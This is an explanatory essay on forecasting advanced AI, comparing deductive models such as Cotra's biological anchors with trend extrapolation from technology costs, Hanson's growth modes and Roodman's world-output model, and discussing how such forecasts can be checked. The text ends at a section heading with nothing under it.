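# Long-run forecasting of advanced AI without precedent: deductive models, trend extrapolation and how each is checked

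## Forecasting a kind of machine that does not exist yet

Long-run AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when an AI system will match or exceed people at most kinds of work, and what will happen if one does. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Governments, companies and research funders make plans that depend on the answers, and published estimates of when AGI will arrive range from a few years away to the next century.

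Most forecasting relies on repetition. A meteorologist makes a forecast every day, learns the next day how accurate it was, and after some years has a record that others can use to decide how far to trust her. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, so no one can build such a record by forecasting it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's review of forecasting methods, lists the lack of any resolved AGI forecast among the basic obstacles to judging forecasters. A good record on other questions helps only a little, since someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still be poor at predicting when machines will do most jobs. The review also cites an older analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had already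 failed.

### Three targets under one name

Forecasters do not all mean the same event when they predict advanced AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that outperform humans at every task) was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor", which sounds similar, was 69 years later, in 2116.

Sarma and colleagues sort the possible targets of a forecast into capability, deployment and societal transformation. Capability is reached when a system that can do the task first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that ability in ordinary products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up in productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the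 first use of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. A test score can be evidence for or against the first forecast, but it does little to settle the second.

### Deduction, extrapolation and some neighbouring terms

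A forecast is a claim about the future that is definite enough to score later, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow.

A deductive model derives its forecast from stated premises about how something works. Anyone who knows that a bath holds 150 litres and the tap runs at 10 litres a minute can predict that the bath will overflow after fifteen minutes, without having seen a bath overflow. Trend extrapolation, the inductive method, fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Parents who mark a child's height on the door frame every year can extrapolate to her next birthday quite well, but the same line would greatly overestimate her height at forty because she will have stopped growing long before then.

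A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one possible course of events, with or without a probability. For example, a couple might work out month by month how they would manage if one of them lost a job in March. This scenario may be useful to them even if they think the job is safe. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Car insurers, for example, set a new driver's premium using the accident records of other drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age and with the same type of car.

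Actual forecasts combine premises with trends. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil started from the premise that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. He then extrapolated Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

### The reference class problem

No rule determines which reference class is correct. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of difficulty. Past coin tosses are a very good guide to the next toss. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by about 20% depending on the dataset, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. It seemed unprecedented, but it could also be classed with failed negotiations,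 states leaving international agreements, or forced currency conversions.

Advanced AI has no close precedent. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, suggests comparing it to the industrial and computer revolutions, biological evolution, or recent scientific advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The choice of comparison can determine the forecast. In the chapter's illustration, a mix of cases from language models, nuclear technology and CRISPR suggests that dangerous uses appear two to five years after a technical breakthrough. A forecaster who used factory electrification to estimate AI's economic effects would expect them to take decades.

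Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no available reference class is useful for forecasting superintelligent AI or the loss of control over it. But they are criticizing estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and their argument is somewhat weaker against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. For those, forecasters can extrapolate from past computing power, spending and test scores, even if nobody is sure how these trends relate to AGI.

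They think deduction fares no better here, and they draw a useful comparison with asteroid risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe, although nobody has observed such an impact. They have records of thousands of small impacts, a relationship between size and frequency that lets them extrapolate to large ones, and an estimate of the energy at which an impact becomes a global disaster. Induction and deduction support each other, and the method works because the system is purely physical. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress or of governance. Without a theory or a reference class, they have to rely on judgment. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts on catastrophic AI risk often give their best guesses because they lack empirical evidence.

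### Erdil's division of labour

If each method is weak by itself, forecasters can use them for different tasks, as *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) does. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they cannot do at all, or do very badly, he prefers reasoning from first principles, based on how much computation the human brain needs for the task, how much training data exists, and what resources it takes to tell a system whether it did the task well. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks of the second kind, so forecasts of that value based only on extrapolation should be far too low.

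Erdil's evidence is a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which a network learns a task from examples, proved that wrong within a decade. Between 2012 and 2019, the most successful systems were good at prediction, and economists began to describe AI as a technology for cheap prediction. Systems that generate text and images then appeared. Erdil also reproduces a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation, question answering and reading comprehension.

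Extrapolating in a straight line is also misleading for a more technical reason, because scores on AI tests tend to stay near the bottom for a while and then climb quickly. Systems at the time of the essay would have scored very low on a test of robotics or remote office work, and a straight line through such scores reaches the top decades or centuries from now. For these tasks, Erdil takes the brain as proof that a machine could do them, and uses the brain's computing needs to derive a rough probability of human-level AI by 2030.

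### Acemoglu's estimate, worked through

Erdil's main example of extrapolation gone wrong is a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and argues that even this may be too high. Erdil rebuilds the number from four rounded inputs:

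- About 20% of tasks in the US, weighted by wages, are ones that large language models could affect.
- Of the tasks open to automation by computer vision, about 23% would be worth automating at current cost. Acemoglu carries this share over to AI in general.
- On the tasks that firms do automate, they save about 30% of the labour cost.
- Labour is about half the cost of those tasks, so the total saving is about 15%.

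The share of the economy that sees any saving is then 0.2 × 0.23, or 4.6%. If a task costs 85% of what it did before, the same money buys 1/0.85 as much of it, a gain of 17.6%. And 4.6% × 17.6% comes to about 0.8%. (Multiplying by the 15% saving directly gives 0.7%, which is closer to the published figure.)

The multiplication rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics. Under this version, as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is the share of tasks affected times the average saving on them. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a deductive model in form, and it doesn't extend a trend curve. Erdil calls it extrapolation because its inputs hold the list of tasks that AI can affect fixed for ten years, based on studies of early language models. He grants that the answer is reasonable for a technology one could describe as "LLMs, but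 better", but he doesn't expect AI in the 2030s to fit that description. One of his reasons is that mathematical performance jumped when developers let models use more computation on each answer, which no list of exposed tasks had allowed for.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *contra acemoglu on ai* raises a separate objection, that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important channels. The post suggests that productivity growth could double if deep learning made research more productive across many fields, and a count of savings on existing tasks would not capture that gain. Both objections seem right to me as far as they go, but neither has been tested.

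 The ten years that the estimate covers run into the mid-2030s.

### The case for trends

Erdil calls extrapolation a well-tested approach that he would endorse in many other domains, and his list of failures is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Frey and Osborne, and the economists who described AI as cheap prediction, didn't fit a curve. They described the AI of their day and assumed that later AI would be more of the same. His closest example to a real extrapolation is a 2012 exercise in which the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Hanson extended their answers to get a forecast of a century or more, but his data points were the experts' impressions.

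Extrapolations of measured quantities have done better. According to CeSIA, the computation that developers use to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2010. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error rate to its size, data and computation, have held across several orders of magnitude. But Epoch AI later judged that a well-known 2018 OpenAI analysis had overstated the growth of computation. Moore's law is also a less clear success than it seems, because chip makers planned around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

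There is much less evidence that deductive forecasts of AGI work. They depend on premises such as the claim that a machine needs roughly as much computation as a brain to do what a brain does, which nobody can test directly until such a machine exists. Kurzweil's forecast date of 2029 has not arrived. Erdil writes that first-principles reasoning seems to fit recent history better, but he is judging in hindsight, with no scored forecasts to support him.

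A narrower version of his argument still holds. A forecaster can use the growth of computation to predict how much computing a future system will have, but not what the system will be able to do with it. If every system so far has scored zero on a task, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. The forecast then needs some other premise, and a forecaster who doesn't state one has usually assumed that scores will stay at zero.

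### Five ways to check a forecast early

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI against the event, but people can look for faults in one while they wait.

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by fitting it to data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. For example, a method could be fitted only to data from before 2015 and used to forecast 2025. This works only where a long series of measurements exists, and it cannot show that the next decade will resemble the ones in the test. Because forecasters already know the outcome, they may also be tempted to pick the method that would have predicted it.

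Researchers can check a model's inputs by measuring the quantities it assumes. For example, they can test Acemoglu's 23% by counting how many of the exposed tasks firms find worth automating. But accurate inputs do not show that the model connects them correctly to its conclusion. Even an exact count of the brain's operations would not settle whether a computer with the same capacity could think.

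Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, offers an alternative input to Acemoglu's framework. It estimates that about 42% of current jobs are exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities, so the figure is not strictly comparable with 20% of tasks. If we nonetheless replace 20% with 42% in Erdil's arithmetic and leave everything else unchanged, the result rises from 0.8% to about 1.7%. If we keep the original 20% but assume that firms automate every exposed task instead of 23% of them, the result is about 3.5%. The exercise shows which premises matter most, but not which values are true, and it cannot account for effects the model omits, such as faster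 scientific research.

One way to check a long-run forecast is to score the near-term predictions it implies. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 should also expect certain visible developments by 2027, and can write them down in advance. But rival long-run forecasts may imply much the same developments by 2027, and skill at forecasting two years ahead may not carry over to twenty. For very rare events, it also takes an impractical number of forecasts to tell which forecaster is better. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scores better under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. This problem is less severe for forecasts of arrival dates, because the probabilities in dispute are usually much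 larger.

The last check is to look for the predicted behaviour in weaker systems that already exist. It suits deductions about how an advanced AI would behave, as opposed to when it will arrive. If experimenters find the behaviour, its cause may still differ from the one in the theory, and if they don't, a defender can reply that the theory only applies to more capable systems. Findings from weaker systems may also carry over only in part. Biologists who had studied only bacteria would have been largely right about the human genetic code, but they would not have known that humans talk.

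## Technology costs and world output: extrapolating trends with a long past

A hindcast works best on long records of many similar things, because then one lucky case cannot determine the result. Product costs come close to this ideal, since people have recorded the yearly costs of transistors, polyethylene, beer and solar panels for decades.

Moore's law is the best-known forecast of this kind. Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers also use the name for a broader claim, that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year. The broader claim allows a fairer test because it also covers industries such as brewing, where companies presumably didn't plan around the forecast as chip makers did.

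### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the broader claim on cost records, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They started with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances, food and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear power. Among the remaining 53, costs fell at very different rates. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, solar panels by about 10% and American milk by about 2%.

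Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the log cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log cost, μ is the drift and n is the shock. A constant drift in the log cost means a constant percentage change in the cost. The shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the log costs and expected the price to return to it.

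To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change over the last m years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year and add up, and the estimate of the drift is slightly off, which matters more the further ahead one extends it. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the error in log cost is

variance ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/m)

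where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ comes from the accumulating shocks and the τ²/m from the mistaken drift, which more years of data would reduce.

Suppose σ is 0.1, so that costs typically stray about 10% from the trend in a year, and the forecaster has ten years of data. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (5 + 2.5), or 0.075, and the standard deviation is 0.27. Because these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.27, or about 1.3, so the true cost should be within a factor of 1.3 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 40), or 0.6, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.2. Most of the error in the twenty-year forecast comes from misestimating the drift.

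### How the forecasts did

For the hindcast, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only six years of data, or five yearly changes. They forecast from every possible starting year to every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Some technologies have much more erratic costs than others, so they divided each forecast error by the recent volatility of its own series before pooling the errors.

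The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because yearly changes in cost are correlated. A year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another, so shocks add up more often than they cancel out. When Farmer and Lafond added this correlation to the model, using one value for all technologies, the predicted errors matched the observed ones quite well over all 20 years. Including the correlation raises the factors in the worked example from 1.3 to about 1.4 at five years, and from 2.2 to about 2.8 at twenty.

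The match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the strength of the correlation (0.63 on their scale) to make the errors fit. Estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, and with that value the predicted errors were too small. Still, adjusting a single number could easily have failed to fit the errors at all twenty horizons.

An error of this size can be small compared with the trend. Transistor costs have yearly shocks of about 0.24. With ten years of data and the correlation included, one standard deviation of forecast error at 20 years is a factor of about 12. But if costs keep falling at their historical rate, transistors will become about 22,000 times cheaper over those 20 years. A computer designer could still learn most of what she needs to know from a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 12.

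Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels, starting from 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their central forecast for 2030 works out to about 15 cents, with roughly a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. Experts' forecasts rarely have error bars that anyone has tested in this way. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

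Nuclear power also shows a weakness in the test. Farmer and Lafond removed it from their sample because they could see from the full record that its costs had not fallen. A forecaster near the start of that record would not have known this. They got much the same result when they repeated the analysis with a random half of the 53 technologies, but that doesn't show what would have happened if they had included the other 13. There are also signs that progress tends to be slower than forecast beyond about 11 years, although few series are long enough to be sure.

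### Does time or production drive costs down?

Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls as time passes. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft, proposed that cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If production stops for five years, Wright's law predicts no improvement in that time, while Moore's law predicts that costs keep falling.

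Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts of six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that uses only annual production, and so captures economies of scale, did worse over short periods. The researchers dropped a law combining Wright's and Moore's from the comparison because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, a common result when a formula is flexible enough to fit noise. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

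The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal had proposed earlier. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every three years, as Moore's law would predict. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all the series that Nagy and colleagues examined. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found the same small advantage for Wright's law, and also found that when one law overshoots, the other usually does too.

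So the hindcasts don't show which law to trust if production suddenly departs from its trend. If total production jumped tenfold in a year, Wright's law in this example would predict a cost drop of about half, while Moore's law would predict a drop of about 7%. Both laws have a good record, but it includes hardly any cases like this one.

### Hanson's growth modes

Farmer and Lafond mention that computers have improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, so Moore's law may only be a good approximation for about 50 years at a time. The world economy shows a similar pattern over a much longer period. US income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no obvious acceleration. But the world economy took a thousand years to double in the first millennium AD, and it doubled between 2000 and 2019.

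Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes this history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, with transitions between them. A mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually becomes most of it. In his revision of May 2000, Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. The version he preferred has three modes:

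| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The doubling time in the last row differs from the world economy's in 2000, which was about 15 years, because in Hanson's fit industry takes over from farming so gradually that the transition was only about half complete by then.

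To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes it will differ from industry by about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. Farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. For a third comparison, he uses animal brains before humans appeared. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and hunting doubled about 152 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three numbers gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

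He estimates the timing in a similar way. Each earlier mode had multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over, and by that standard the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when he wrote, and he concludes only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. (He later described a possible one, an economy of brain emulations.)

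The forecast depends heavily on how the curves are joined. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and uses the same number of adjustable parameters. But this splits industry into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. If the next mode resembles past ones, its doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

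World output has grown more slowly than Hanson's preferred fit predicted. By 2020, when farming and industry were supposed to contribute equally, the growth rate should have been halfway between theirs, at about 5.5% a year. World output would then double in 12 or 13 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. This is evidence against that particular curve, but it is little evidence either way on whether a new growth mode will appear.

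### Roodman's curve to infinity

Other researchers see a single process of continual acceleration. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year, as the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from five in the early 1950s to about two and a half.

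David Roodman applied the idea to world output while working at the research funder Open Philanthropy. He published a general account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The core of his model is the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and output grows exponentially. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. One reason to expect this is that ideas can be shared. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents.

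An economy like this reaches infinity at a finite date because its doublings keep getting shorter. With B equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 40 years. The time remaining until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate.

Roodman adds a small depreciation term and also random shocks, so that a plague or a change of climate can put history on a slower path. The model then gives a range of possible outputs for each date. His preferred version uses data from 10,000 BC onwards and estimates B at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Some versions that begin a million years ago, or use annual figures after 1950, give medians as early as 2041 or as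 late as 2060.

Nobody, including Roodman, thinks output will be infinite. He suggests reading the result as a sign that growth could increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy could collapse. According to the forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his model gives a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

### Testing the curve against earlier data

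When the model is fitted to all the data since 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. This is an easy test because the model has been fitted to the same data it is tested on, so Roodman also ran a harder one. For each observation, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 possible continuations, and checked where the real figure fell among them. If the model were correct, the real figures' positions would be scattered between high and low with no pattern over time.

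For dates before about 1500, there was often too little earlier data to fit the model. For later dates, the model predicted too little output during the first century of the industrial revolution, missing the largest acceleration in the record. It predicted too much output for the period since 1960 because it projected more acceleration than occurred.

Another of Roodman's checks shows the recent miss more concretely. With data ending in 2000, the median predicted date for infinite output was 2031. Adding 19 years of data, to 2019, moved that date 16 years later, to 2047. With an alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, the median date was 2022.

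Roodman's model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, not from how fast the economy is currently growing. If we leave out the shocks and depreciation, output becoming infinite in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas actual growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7%. If we start from 3.7% and keep Roodman's value of B, output becomes infinite in about 2069.

### Poor data and slower growth

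The ancient data are partly guesswork. Roodman uses error ranges of 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. One of Hanson's earliest data points comes from a 1984 estimate of half a million people, but Roodman found that the area and population density in the original paper multiply to nearly ten million. Many dates before 1500 have no income figures, so Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. In his series, income therefore drops slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

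Roodman tested how much errors in the figures matter. Lowering all the figures by their margin of error, which changes the oldest most, moves the median date only from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all go in the same direction, but it is weak evidence about errors that change the shape of the curve. In a discussion of the post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman conceded that, with figures this poor, we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from an informal debate.

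He defends the mathematics by arguing that data can't contradict a curve that has no model of its errors. If any distance between the curve and the data counts as noise, then even the Manhattan skyline fits world history. Because he stated an error model, he could find that growth since 1960 was too low to fit his curve.

The slowdown is a more serious problem for the idea of continual acceleration. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after it was taking longer still. The idea of growth modes fits this slowdown better, because growth within a mode is supposed to be steady.

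The growth rate may have been falling in recent history rather than holding steady. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. A productivity index that gains 2 points a year grows by 2% a year when it is at 100, but by only 1% when it reaches 200. They report that this additive model, unlike the exponential one, gives useful long-term forecasts of productivity.

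*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the best argument that growth could accelerate again despite the slowdown. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. Then fertility fell as countries grew richer, and extra output no longer led to extra people. If new ideas also become harder to find, as many economists believe, the number of researchers has to keep growing just to prevent a slowdown. This would explain why the growth rate in the leading economies has been flat for 150 years. Growth could accelerate again if extra output once more led to extra workers, which AI that can do human work might make possible.

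I find this explanation fairly convincing, but it means the forecast no longer rests on the historical curve alone. It also needs the premise that AI can replace human workers, including researchers, and we can't tell from the historical data whether that is true. As a fallback that doesn't need this premise, Open Philanthropy's report argues that growth has changed before and that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another change. That seems right, but it supports only an unspecified probability of faster growth, without a date.

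### What the cost record cannot tell us about a new regime

The success of the cost forecasts gives little support to forecasts like Hanson's or Roodman's, even though all of them extrapolate long trends. Farmer and Lafond tested whether trends continue. Their records include some breaks, where costs began to fall faster or slower, and the error ranges allow for breaks of about that size but not for much larger ones. If a technology's costs were falling by 5% a year, with the same σ and m as in the earlier example, and the decline suddenly became ten times as fast, the cost after five years would be more than six standard deviations below the forecast. The transitions in Hanson's history were changes of more than a hundredfold.

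Farmer and Lafond could also pool 53 technologies and check whether one model fit them all, but there is only one world economy. Roodman considered testing his model separately on different continents before global trade connected them, but Eurasia makes up most of the world total, and the record for the Americas is too short and uncertain. That leaves Hanson's three transitions, one of which is really a comparison with animal brains. To estimate error ranges for a change of regime, a forecaster would need data from many economies that had each gone through several such changes.

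The cost results don't automatically extend to other AI trends either. For example, METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do measures ability, not cost, so it has to be tested separately.

Even if we knew that a break was coming, we couldn't infer its direction from the past trend. In one of Roodman's simulations, economic activity uses up natural resources. Output accelerates for a long time, as in his other simulations, but falls to zero when the resources run out. To predict whether output will collapse like this or grow explosively, a forecaster has to know what the economy will run short of and whether machines can supply it.

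## The brain as a yardstick for computing power

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 is one of several based on estimating how many operations a brain performs and projecting when an affordable machine will perform as many. Such a forecast can be wrong if either the brain estimate or the projected price of computing is wrong.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^13 operations per second and expected computers to match it around 2010. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 was a thousand times higher, but his date was only 19 years later. Raising the estimate a thousandfold adds about ten doublings, which delays the date by only about 20 years if computing power doubles every two years.

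Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure well before 2010, and human-level AI did not appear. He had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a modern AI system also has to be trained, which takes far more computation than running it for a second. Later forecasters therefore try to estimate how much computation the training would take.

### A human upbringing in FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating the brain's computation, such as counting the signals that cross its synapses. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. Erdil starts from the same figure. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a human upbringing comes to

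10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Developers have already passed this level. Erdil dates the crossing to about 2023, though Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the human figure, by 2026.

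None of the systems that first crossed 10^24 FLOP could do everything a 30-year-old can. If Carlsmith's figure is roughly right, a lifetime's computation was not enough with the training methods of 2023. Erdil argues that a developer could build a network to do any task the brain can do, given the brain's speed, a lifetime's computation, the data a person sees while growing up and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already have the speed, the computation and, for most tasks, the data, so he concludes that they lack the algorithm.

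That conclusion depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP per second, an upbringing takes 10^26 FLOP, an amount developers have only recently reached. The calculation doesn't set a minimum either, because a machine might learn with less computation than a person does. It might also make up for a poor algorithm by using much more. And the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child is born with.

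### Cotra's six anchors

Also in 2020, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used this kind of arithmetic to produce a probability distribution. Her report became known as "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors". She announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" because she had worked mostly on the structure.

Her target was a "transformative model", a single trained AI whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a developer would be able to afford it. For the first part she used six anchors, each a different way of deriving a training requirement from biology. Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, gives these central estimates and weights:

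| Anchor | What the developer has to pay for | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network on examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
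| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime anchor adds a large penalty to the calculation from the last section. Cotra started from about 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^24, and she thought even that was too low. Human-made devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would be transformative, but AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, was plainly not transformative.

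For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Neurons have existed for hundreds of millions of years, or somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, so the total of 10^41 operations implies several thousand operations per second per animal.

The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from the brain's speed and use the proportions of existing networks to work out how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that speed would have. Scaling laws then give the number of examples it needs to learn from. The total is roughly

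training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time the network takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

Cotra named the length of an example as her largest source of uncertainty. She calls it the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. A single sentence may be enough for a network that answers true-or-false questions. For one that runs a company, it could take years, and each example would require correspondingly more computation.

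The genome anchor uses the same scaling laws with fewer parameters and long examples. The idea is that a developer would search for a good learner as evolution did, but much more efficiently.

### From FLOP to a date

Cotra then projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and level off after a millionfold fall.
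- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

After 2025, spending would grow 1.4-fold a year, and cheaper computation and better algorithms would each contribute a factor of about 1.3. Together, these would increase the largest training run's effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, about 2.5-fold a year.

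For each year, Cotra calculated the probability that a developer could afford the required computation. In a simplified version, each anchor is a single number. A developer who can afford 10^34 FLOP at 2020 efficiency has reached the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which together carry 30% of the weight, so the probability is 30%. At 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the developer also reaches the medium-horizon anchor, and the probability jumps to 60%. In the full version, each anchor covers a wide range of values, so the probability rises smoothly.

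The result was a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. This was early for a formal model at the time. In Epoch AI's later comparison of forecasts, three other models had medians after 2100.

Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of an early arrival, because of bottlenecks such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance of arrival in the long run, because researchers would probably find routes that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

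### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

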